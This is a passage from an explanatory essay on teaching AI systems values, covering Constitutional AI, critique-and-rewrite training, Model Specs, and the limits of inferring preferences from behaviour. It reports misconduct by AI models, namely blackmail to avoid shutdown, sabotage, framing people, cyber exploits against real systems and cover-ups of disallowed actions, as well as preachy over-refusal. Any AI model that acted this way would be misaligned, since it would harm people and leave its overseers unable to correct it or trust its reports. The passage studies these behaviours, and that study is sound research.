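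3. The model critiqued its draft according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle asked for anything harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal.
4. The model rewrote the draft in light of the critique. It repeated the critique and the rewriting, with a new random principle each time, until it had four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep it useful, they added responses to 135,296 ordinary requests.

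In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses, A and B, to each harmful request. A separate feedback model read both, along with one of 16 principles for comparing responses, such as choosing the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Its probabilities for the two answers became the label:

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

The preference model gives each response a score, r, and predicts which is better with the formula that T-REX applies to ranked demonstrations. The prediction matches the label when

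r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The preference model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to score well.

When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it usually assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. Under the equation, a label of 99 percent requires a gap of 4.6 between the scores, and training on such overconfident labels led the assistant to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by keeping these labels between 40 and 60 percent, which limits the gap to about 0.4.

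Crowdworkers then compared the finished models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on principles were less harmful than those trained on human judgments of harm. They also explained their objections instead of giving evasive refusals. Part of this lead comes from new instructions that told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, whereas the older human labels had favored evasion. Too much training made the new models preachy, and they added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful requests.

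The method also makes the standard easier to inspect, because anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them. The standard implied by tens of thousands of human comparisons is impossible to work out by reading them.

### Rewriting a spiteful reply

Bai and colleagues had a model revise its own drafts, but a model could also revise a person's words in the same way. Suppose someone writes on a forum that they are about to put their savings into a café, and a stranger replies, "Only an idiot signs a five-year lease for a first café. You'll close in a year, owe rent for the other four, and deserve it."

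A filter for cruelty would delete this reply. A critique based on what a wise, polite and friendly person would say might instead separate the cruel insult and wish for failure from the sound warning about rent. The revision could then read: "I'd be careful about a five-year lease for a first café. If you close after a year, you could still owe rent for the other four."

The revision keeps the useful fact about leases and still disagrees with someone who was probably hoping for encouragement. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, described a similar aim in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), treating telling people something hard to hear, without harshness, as a form of care. The revision also keeps the naive plan that tempts people to sneer, and pairs it with a decent response. If most critical replies to such posts are sneers, deleting the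 sneers would leave mainly flattering replies, and a model trained on those would learn to flatter.

Rewriting has its biggest advantage over filtering when most of the examples show misconduct. In the earlier example with 995 rolling stops and five full stops, the car would still roll through about 95 percent of the time after a filter removed 90 percent of the rolling stops. If the same classifier instead selected recordings to rewrite, and every rewrite showed a full stop, the dataset would have about 900 full stops and 100 rolling ones, and the car would roll through about 10 percent of the time. False positives would do little harm, because a rewritten full stop would still be a full stop. However, rewriting a drive is much harder than rewriting a sentence, because a new action changes what the camera would have recorded afterwards.

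Revision can also remove too much. In Bai and colleagues' tests, each round made the responses less harmful but also lowered their helpfulness scores, and most of the reduction in harm came from the first round. A critique that goes too far might remove the warning about rent along with the insult. Revised replies also misrepresent how strangers talk to one another, which matters if a model has to recognize spite as well as avoid it. Keeping the original reply and its critique with the revision would preserve that information.

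### A critic trained on the same record

A model that critiques cruelty learned what cruelty is from human text, which contains plenty of it. If the people who wrote that text treat some form of contempt as normal, the model may do the same.

A model can learn to recognize lies from text written by people who lie, because the text contains their judgments as well as their conduct. People who lie still condemn lying, particularly when others do it. Bai and colleagues found some evidence that this works. On 221 pairs of responses that Anthropic researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, models picked the better response well over 90 percent of the time. After the researchers added 217 harder pairs, large models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate on the full set as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. But the researchers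 had decided which answers were right, so the test measures agreement with them. It can't reveal a fault that both they and the writers of the training text overlooked.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, somebody asked how to steal from a grocery store. After the first revision, the model wrote that its response was perfect. In the fourth round, it wrote that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts, and the largest models revised nearly as well without a critique. The improvement therefore probably came more from the model's general sense of what a harmless response looks like than from the reasoning in its critiques.

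To find a bias that shows only in overall rates, a developer could give the critic pairs of cases that differ only in the person's group and ask it whether the treatment differs.

### A standard from stories

A critic could learn its standard from text that people wrote to teach right from wrong. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in an American children's magazine since the 1940s. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each sentence comes labeled as proper or improper behavior. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained classifiers on half of them.

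On the other half, the best classifier correctly labeled the character's behavior as proper or improper 91 percent of the time. Twenty people who tried the task averaged 82 percent. The classifier had probably learned the comic's own conventions, which the people had not studied.

Frazier and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 555 plot ideas from a 1928 handbook for writers, using labels on which crowdworkers had nearly all agreed. Without further training, the best classifier was right 74 percent of the time. The reported error rates imply that about three quarters of the plot ideas had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have scored just as well, though it would have missed some improper behavior that the classifier detected. On summaries of science fiction, the best score was 73 percent, compared with about 63 percent for always giving the more common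 label. After training on some examples from the new material, the best classifiers reached 84 and 87 percent.

A classifier trained on the children's comic *Goofus and Gallant* transferred only partly to adult fiction, although later language models might do better. Frazier and colleagues note that the comic reflects American norms, and that anyone could train a classifier to prefer Goofus's behavior by swapping the labels.

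### Critiques of flawed demonstrations

Critiques can also guide a system that learns physical tasks from flawed demonstrations. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assumed access to a small set of expert demonstrations and a large set of mixed quality. They wrote rules that turn measurements, such as the distance to an object, into a short description of each recorded action. The description covers how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the movement should change.

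They trained a small language model to predict this description from the situation and the action. A policy then learned by minimizing

L_clone + λ max(0, C(policy) − C(expert))

L_clone is the loss for departing from the expert's action. C measures how poorly an action fits the description of what the expert did, and λ is a weight the researchers set. The policy incurs a penalty whenever its action fits that description worse than the expert's does. The language model learns from the flawed demonstrations how good and bad actions differ.

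In simulation, this raised a standard cloning policy's success rate at putting a lid on a box from 55 to 80 percent, and at pushing two blocks into place from 34 to 47 percent. It made almost no difference to inserting a peg in a hole. When the researchers reduced each description to a single reward, success with the box was only 64 percent. Replacing the sentences with three category labels gave 82 percent, so at least on this task, the benefit came from separating three kinds of information rather than from the wording.

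Success with the box depended heavily on accurate descriptions. It fell to 56 percent when the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the actions, and to 55 percent when OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote them. That model's judgments of whether an action was good matched the rules only 46 percent of the time. Constitutional AI could work with poor critiques because the assistant learned from the revisions, but here the policy learns from the critique itself.

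Yang and colleagues also tested the method without a clean set of expert demonstrations. They used their descriptions to select runs of apparently good actions. In the hardest version of the box task, only 33 percent of the selected examples came from experts. Their method succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for cloning. It did not need a majority of good demonstrations, because written rules defined what counted as good.

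These rules were for judging skill, however, and a robot's grip is easy to measure. A similar system for nursing home carers would need descriptions such as "the carer is humiliating the resident", which no sensor can supply. A language model would have to write them, which again raises the question of whether the critic is reliable.

### Vague and conflicting principles

Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles ad hoc, and many overlapped. Using more of them did not make the revisions noticeably less harmful. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* by testing a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They were looking for subtle faults that human feedback might miss, such as a stated desire for power. They concluded that general and specific principles both have value.

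A very broad principle leaves nearly everything to the model's interpretation. Narrower principles can conflict, as honesty and kindness sometimes do when somebody shares a bad plan. Bai and colleagues handled such conflicts by drawing principles at random and having the preference model average over them, so nobody decided which principle should take priority.

Anthropic now relies on a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. The podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) put its length at 20,000 words and discussed its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. According to Axios, the earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one leaves more to judgment in each situation. Two people led the work,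 but the new constitution's listed authors include several Claude models, so systems that learned from human text helped write the standard for their successors.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company explains that models need to understand human values to exercise good judgment where their instructions run out. It organized the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes:

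| Value | What it asks of a model |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimization | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
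| Care | Consider everyone affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work |

OpenAI's Model Spec uses a "chain of command" to resolve conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within what developers allow. This settles whose instruction takes priority, but two values can still conflict when only one person is giving instructions. The Spec's reference to relevant social and professional norms makes it a hybrid in Kim and colleagues' sense. Somebody has to decide which norms are relevant, since even rolling through stop signs is a social norm in many places.

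Examples can show how to weigh values against each other, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the spec solid but objects that in many of its new examples, several considerations already point to the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case.

Precise rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, such as the robbed pharmacy in Wu and Lin's example. This is the usual defense of vague principles, and it is a good reason to leave room for judgment. But the vaguer a principle is, the more the model relies on concepts it learned from the human record to apply it, and the more influence any bias in those concepts has.

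### Learning the words or the conduct

A model could learn to recite its principles without following them. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always follow the constitution. OpenAI has said that its models don't yet fully meet its new Model Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them absorb the principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

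In earlier tests at Anthropic, some models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. To study what it takes to change a model's conduct, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and then trained it further on different kinds of examples.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
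|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct in such dilemmas, with better reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with better reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Good advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The 15 percent figure is a reason to doubt that deleting bad examples is enough. A language model had screened about 10,000 transcripts to ensure that the assistant behaved well in every one, and the dilemmas closely resembled the test, but training on these transcripts removed only about a third of the misconduct. Screening with the preference model that Anthropic used at the time worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model was poor at recognizing good behavior in these situations, which supports the worry about critics.

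To get better reasons, the researchers generated responses with an added instruction, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, then removed the instruction before training. The responses discussed the ethics of the choice instead of only avoiding the bad option. The instruction may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

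The advice examples are more impressive because they differ so much from the test. In each one, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. Claude wrote a response to each dilemma and then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. Without the rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. This revision step, which follows Bai and colleagues but uses a far longer text, accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

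In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. The difference may be that the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* described the characters' reasons and inner lives.

To check whether models were only reciting the constitution, the researchers compared how well models remembered it with how they behaved. Models that recalled more facts about it also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less, so they had learned more than the wording. But their answers changed when they were asked what "you" think instead of what Claude thinks. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can know what its character is supposed to value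 without fully adopting those values.

Training a model on cases like those in a test can also make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Other researchers have had mixed success in getting good conduct to carry over to new situations. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with an open 20-billion-parameter model but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

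Misconduct has also persisted outside experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, argues that the company increasingly needs such research to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. The incidents are compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show that training on reasons and varied examples carries over to new situations better than training on good conduct alone, but not that it carries over everywhere. Their experiments mostly used older and smaller Claude models, but Anthropic had applied these methods to every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 on, so at least some of the Claude models in these incidents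 presumably had the improved training. Teaching a model the reasons for its principles doesn't yet make it follow them reliably in unfamiliar situations.

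## Whether wrongdoing can be told apart from error

A carer in a nursing home snatches the spoon from a resident who is slow to eat. Perhaps the carer values kindness but lost patience at the end of a double shift, or perhaps they enjoy frightening people who can't complain and did what they intended. A recording would look the same in both cases.

A system that clones behavior copies the carer's act whether it was wrongdoing or error, but a system that infers a reward function has to decide what the carer was trying to do. In the earlier example of two carers, kindness and cruelty explained the behavior equally well once the model allowed for people who reliably pick the worse action. This is a special case of a general result, which holds even for a system that has seen everything a person would ever do.

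### Planners and rewards

The result comes from Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R, with values from −1 to 1, stands for what the person wants. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into conduct, including skill, habits, biases and lapses. It takes a reward function and returns a policy:

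p(R) = π

A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person if p(R) is the policy that person follows. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so the only remaining problem is choosing among the compatible pairs, and more recordings can't help with that.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Nobody would propose such a planner as a realistic model of a person, but no behavior could rule it out, so a person's behavior alone is consistent with any values at all.

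A system can't escape this problem by acting cautiously. Suppose it can't tell whether kindness earns 1 and cruelty −1, or the reverse. The wrong choice earns 2 less than the right one. Flipping a coin earns 0 on average, which is 1 less than the right choice in either case, and no other policy guarantees a smaller shortfall. This illustrates a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one. Mindermann and Armstrong apply the theorem to their own problem.

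### Three explanations of one cruel act

Mindermann and Armstrong construct three pairs that fit any policy whatsoever. They call these pairs degenerate, since each explains a person's conduct in a trivial way. Two of them use a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, or the negative of that function. Applied to the snatched spoon, the pairs look like this:

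| Planner | Reward for cruelty | Reward for kindness | What it implies about the carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (returns the same policy for any reward) | 0 | 0 | Wants nothing and acts out of pure habit |
| Greedy (picks the action with the highest immediate reward) | 1 | 0 | Wanted to be cruel and succeeded |
| Anti-greedy (picks the action with the lowest immediate reward) | −1 | 0 | Wanted to avoid cruelty and did the exact opposite |

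All three planners predict the carer's behavior perfectly, but a system would learn different values from each. With the indifferent planner, it learns that nothing matters. With the greedy planner, it learns to be cruel. With the anti-greedy planner, it happens to learn kindness in this case, but only because it assumes that people want the opposite of what they do. If a carer gently wiped a resident's face, it would infer that the carer disliked gentleness.

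Most people would explain the carer differently. They would guess that the carer values kindness and usually acts on it, but fails when exhausted. This pair is compatible with the record too, and so is its mirror image, in which the carer values cruelty, usually fails to achieve it, and succeeds only when exhausted. Every planner p has a negative, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R)

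The two minus signs cancel, so reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged.

### Why simplicity does not help

The mirror-image explanation sounds absurd, and the obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

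Suppose the shortest program for the carer's policy is a million characters long. Running the planner from any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy and takes very little additional code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million characters. Adding two short instructions to the policy's program produces the greedy pair. One gives 1 to the action that the policy picks, and the other chooses the action with the highest reward. Together they add perhaps a few hundred characters. The other two degenerate pairs are about as short, so all three are close to the simplest explanations possible.

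The sensible explanation is probably longer. The policy specifies what the carer does after ten hours at work, but not which part of that behavior counts as a failure. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to quantify the bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

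*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) offers this part of its argument as a conjecture. One NIPS reviewer objected that an earlier draft had assumed the conjecture without argument, but found the reply convincing. Another complained that the paper involved no human subjects, and pointed out that existing methods perform well enough in practice despite the ambiguity.

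The mirror-image argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Adding two minus signs takes a few characters, however long the original program is, so even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, an explanation with exactly opposite values would be nearly as simple. The argument does assume a reasonable programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right answer is one character long, but only if they already knew the right answer.

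Other measures of simplicity work no better. In the appendices to the 2017 preprint of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, adding the program's running time to its length does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Keeping only the reward function simple favors a reward of zero, and keeping only the planner simple favors the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but probably not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

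### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. One such assumption, Boltzmann rationality, rules out the anti-greedy planner. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this assumption too strong for people with systematic biases, but they expect a weaker one to be enough.

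They trace their result to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that facts alone never settle what ought to be. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use the same point against imitation. The parallel between Hume's point and their result is open to dispute, since what the carer wants is arguably a fact about the carer's mind and not an "ought". But calling the snatched spoon a mistake means that the carer should have acted differently by the carer's own standards, and a recording of the act doesn't include those standards.

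People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share normative assumptions. A system could use these assumptions, for instance by learning from people's judgments about who has made a mistake. It would still have to assume that those judgments are right.

The agreement also has limits. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Disagreement seems especially likely where a culture approves of a harsh practice. If a parent hits a child, one observer may see a loss of temper, while another may see a parent successfully acting on a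 belief in discipline.

Regret offers more specific evidence. If the carer apologizes to the resident that evening and asks for shorter shifts, a lapse looks much more likely than a taste for cruelty. Stated ideals help similarly, and are plentiful in the text that language models learn from. The theorem still applies, because an apology is one more action in the policy, and the mirror-image carer, who values cruelty, would apologize too. Someone has to add the assumption that sincere regret reveals what a person values. This is reasonable, but applying it takes judgment, since a carer may also apologize to keep their job.

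Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help as well. The preprint describes a hand of poker in which Alice holds a full house and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his behavior that she will probably lose. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell these opposite motives apart, even though they lead to the same action, by checking whether she based her calculation on the cards or on Bob's behavior.

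It may be possible to read a program's decision procedure, provided the variables mean what their names suggest, but nobody can read a carer's this way. Without that access, an observer would normally watch Alice play other hands, especially ones where she knew what Bob held. The preprint notes that people who interpret others this way are already making many normative assumptions.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that moral judgment depends on intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals (what someone would have done if things had been different). They doubt that a system can capture all of this by inferring preferences from behavior. Counterfactuals are useful for judging the carer's behavior. If the carer is rough only when no relatives are visiting, exhaustion is a poor explanation, and the carer probably knows that other people would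 object.

The theorem therefore rules out only systems that assume nothing about people, and every practical method assumes something. With a few assumptions that most people would accept, a system could tell many lapses apart from people's goals. Those assumptions would then be part of the system's moral standard, and anyone who rejected them could reject what the system inferred.

### Wrongdoing that is not a mistake

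Suppose a system has the right assumptions and correctly infers that the carer snatched the spoon for fun. The carer has no regrets and would do it again. A model of human error would not correct this, because the planner worked perfectly and the cruelty is in the reward function.

Dishonesty can be just as deliberate. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shopper that can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the shopper, and getting caught costs the equivalent of $100. Buying it gains the shopper $30, while stealing it gains an expected $60 minus $100 times the chance of getting caught. If that chance is below 30 percent, stealing is the rational choice. A system that applied IRL to such shoppers would learn to steal, as Arnold and colleagues point out, while correctly inferring what the shoppers wanted.

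The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped develop IRL, has proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, learned mainly from human behavior. Taken literally, this would include satisfying the carer's preference for frightening residents. *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides by Russell, lists "nasty" among the properties of real people and suggests that a machine should "zero out negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism, pride and envy.

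One way to write this is to split what a person i wants into a part that concerns their own life, wᵢ, and a part that depends on how well others are doing:

Uᵢ = wᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ wⱼ

The coefficient cᵢⱼ is positive if person i is glad when person j does well, and negative if i gains when j suffers. Russell's proposal amounts to setting every negative c to zero before adding up what everybody wants.

Reducing the negative terms isn't enough. Suppose an act of cruelty harms a resident by 10 units, and each person who enjoys watching has a c of −0.5 and so gains 5. With one spectator, the harm outweighs the pleasure. With three, the total is positive and the machine would approve of the act. If programmers counted sadistic pleasure at 1 percent of its strength, each spectator would add 0.05, and an audience of more than 200 would still make the total positive. An online video can easily reach that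 many. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, makes the same point about genocide. If the persecutors' satisfaction has any weight at all, some ratio of persecutors to victims would justify the killing. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell's gut feeling is that programmers could successfully "down-weight" harmful preferences, but a weight of zero, as in his slides, is much safer.

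Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open research problems. In a reply that appears in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he also rejects "putting in values", because it is very hard to get them exactly right and potentially catastrophic to get them wrong. A rule that gives sadism no weight is in tension with this view, since it puts in at least one value. Russell could fairly answer that excluding a few kinds of preference is much less risky than writing a complete moral code.

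### Whose wishes count

Philosophers and economists faced this problem decades earlier, because utilitarianism also adds up what people want. Chang retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In one society, the government taxes a rich man to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor man torture the rich one for pleasure. If the gains and losses are the same in both societies, a theory based only on amounts of satisfaction must rate them equally.

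One remedy is to protect potential victims with rights. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, considers this premature and argues that people should first try to clean any "dirty" preferences. Goodin attributes the difficulty to theorists, who usually treat preferences as mere rankings of outcomes and ignore what lies beneath them. Chang describes Goodin's method as an "input filter", which excludes certain kinds of desire before the rest are added up. Goodin justifies such filters by arguing that the decision to make social choices by adding up preferences itself has implications for which preferences can count.

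The economist John Harsanyi used two filters. One, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977), counts only people's "true" preferences, as distinct from those they show in their behavior. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making choices. This is a test of reflective endorsement, meaning whether the person would stand by the wish after careful thought. It would exclude the exhausted carer's lapse.

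Harsanyi saw that this was not enough, since a sadist may be calm and well informed. He therefore also judged preferences by their content, excluding "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they are true preferences. He reasoned that our moral obligations to others rest on general goodwill, and goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality does not count in defining the common good.

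The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. By Chang's account, he wanted utilitarians to count only personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and to leave out external preferences, which concern what other people should get. Otherwise, he argued, a person's chances would depend partly on how much respect or affection others have for them. He called counting external preferences a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is a form of undercounting, which denies equal concern to the people who hold them.

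Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it needs to prove, but thinks the better reason to exclude these preferences is their content. People find utilitarianism appealing because it gives everyone's interests equal weight, and a wish that some people get less because of who they are contradicts that idea.

Dworkin's filter excludes altruism as well as malice, so it would discard a kind carer's concern for the residents along with a cruel carer's contempt. This isn't a problem for public policy, because a government that adds up everyone's interests still counts the residents' own wish for gentle treatment. But a system that learns how to treat residents by inferring what carers value would lose the concern it needs to learn.

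### Testing the filters

The filters give different results in many ordinary cases. In the table, "harm" is a test that excludes any wish for another person to be worse off, like Harsanyi's second filter or Russell's proposal. "External" is Dworkin's test.

| Conduct or wish | Reflective endorsement | Harm | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exhausted carer is rough in order to finish sooner | Excluded | Kept | Kept |
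| A carer enjoys frightening residents and has no regrets | Kept | Excluded | Excluded |
| A shopper steals for gain and has no regrets | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| An official openly favors their own ethnic group but wishes others no ill | Kept | Kept | Excluded |
| A victim wants an attacker to suffer | Usually kept | Excluded | Excluded |
| An athlete wants to beat a rival | Kept | Unclear | Unclear |
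| A believer wants to ban something for everyone's good | Usually kept | Kept | Excluded |

Theft passes every test, and most fraud would too. The thief wants the trinket for personal use and doesn't care whether the shopkeeper suffers. Adding up everyone's interests may not show that the theft is wrong either. If the trinket is priced at $30 and is worth $30 to the shop and $60 to the shopper, buying it leaves the shopper $30 better off and the shop no worse off. Stealing it without getting caught leaves the shopper $60 better off and the shop $30 worse off, so the total gain is $30 either way.

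Harsanyi needs a filter to exclude cruelty, but he can deal with most dishonesty by comparing rules. He holds that people should judge general rules instead of single acts. If the rule let people break a promise whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it, nobody could rely on promises, and people would stop doing useful things in return for them. The same reasoning applies to theft.

Another weakness of reflective endorsement is that people can reflect carefully and still approve of terrible things. Harsanyi himself observes that most people raised in slave-holding or caste societies claimed a clear moral intuition that their society's practices were justified. He might answer that they would have changed their minds if they had known all the facts and reasoned perfectly. That may be true of many of them, but there is no way to test it.

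The test also gives great power to whoever decides what a person would want on reflection. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that excluding rash choices makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The preprint with the poker example gives a mathematical argument for a similar worry. A machine that models someone as irrational can better satisfy that person's inferred preferences by changing how they behave, so a machine that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them. As a partial safeguard, Russell suggests that machines learn people's "meta-preferences" about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable.

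A victim may want an attacker to suffer out of resentment, which is on Harsanyi's list of excluded feelings. But people also punish to uphold norms that protect everyone, and Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* separates such punishment from spite, envy and malice. Both someone who punishes to uphold a norm and someone who acts from spite will accept a loss to make another person worse off. To tell the two apart by their behavior, an observer would need to know what the target had done and whether the punisher would be satisfied if the target reformed without suffering.

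A thought experiment in Law's *Evil Pleasure Is Good For You!* (2008) helps separate the good that punishment does from the pleasure people take in it. Two superheroes achieve the same results and cause the same suffering, but one enjoys the villains' pain. If that pleasure contributes to the hero's well-being, a utilitarian has to prefer the world with the sadistic hero. With a harm filter, the two worlds rank equally, because the filter removes the pleasure but still counts the safety of the people rescued in favor of the punishment. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not this protects anyone, will still object, and using the filter means rejecting their view. Playford's *No, It Isn't* (2018) replies to Law by distinguishing evil pleasures from virtuous ones, which suggests that the pleasure itself may need sorting.

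**Competitive pride.** Russell groups pride with envy, and a rival's failure can satisfy both. Suppose an athlete cares about the gap between their own performance and a rival's. Training harder would widen the gap, but so would an injury to the rival, and a machine that served this preference without filtering it might arrange the injury. If the machine ignored the rival's performance, it would help the athlete run faster but place no value on winning. That seems right for envy of a neighbor's house, but it misses much of what people enjoy about sport, where the rival has agreed to compete. An athlete who wants to excel would be disappointed to win because a rival was injured, so their reaction to the injury would be evidence of what they want.

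**Religious prohibition.** Some religious wishes are easy to exclude. In his reply to Gardels, Russell says that if a belief requires killing you, "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time". A harder case is a believer who wants to ban contraception in the sincere hope of saving people from sin. A harm filter keeps this wish because the believer means well. Reflective endorsement also keeps it unless the belief rests on a factual error, and believers and nonbelievers disagree about whether it does. Dworkin's filter excludes the wish to forbid other people from doing wrong, though *Is There a Right to Pornography?* calls the question of how far people should have the right to do the wrong thing an old problem for liberals.

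However, Dworkin's filter can also exclude people's moral choices about their own lives. Chang considers an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more. This preference depends on a view about what others should get, so Dworkin would not count it. A planner who followed Dworkin would have a reason to push the ascetic into consuming more. Chang proposes to count moral and religious beliefs when they concern the life a person wants to lead, and to ignore them when they concern how others should live. Under this rule, a machine would help a believer keep a fast but would not stop the neighbors from eating. The rule is roughly right for prohibitions, but it also discards a carer's concern for residents.

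All tests of content have to identify what a wish is for, which raises the same difficulty as the snatched spoon. Dworkin's example is a white applicant who supports a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may want less competition for places, which is a personal preference, or may feel contempt for black people, which is an external one. The vote looks the same either way, and Dworkin accepted that democracies can't separate the two kinds of preference in people's votes. He proposed giving people rights that no majority can override, in cases where prejudice is likely to have influenced the result.

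Similarly, a value-learning system wouldn't have to know why a carer snatched the spoon to follow a rule against treating residents that way. Such a rule is anchored in Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's sense, because its authority doesn't come from how carers behave. It also covers the theft that gets through every filter in the table. But it covers only conduct that somebody thought to write down, so in a new situation the system would still need some idea of what the carers it learned from were trying to do.

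## Whether removing examples removes the trait

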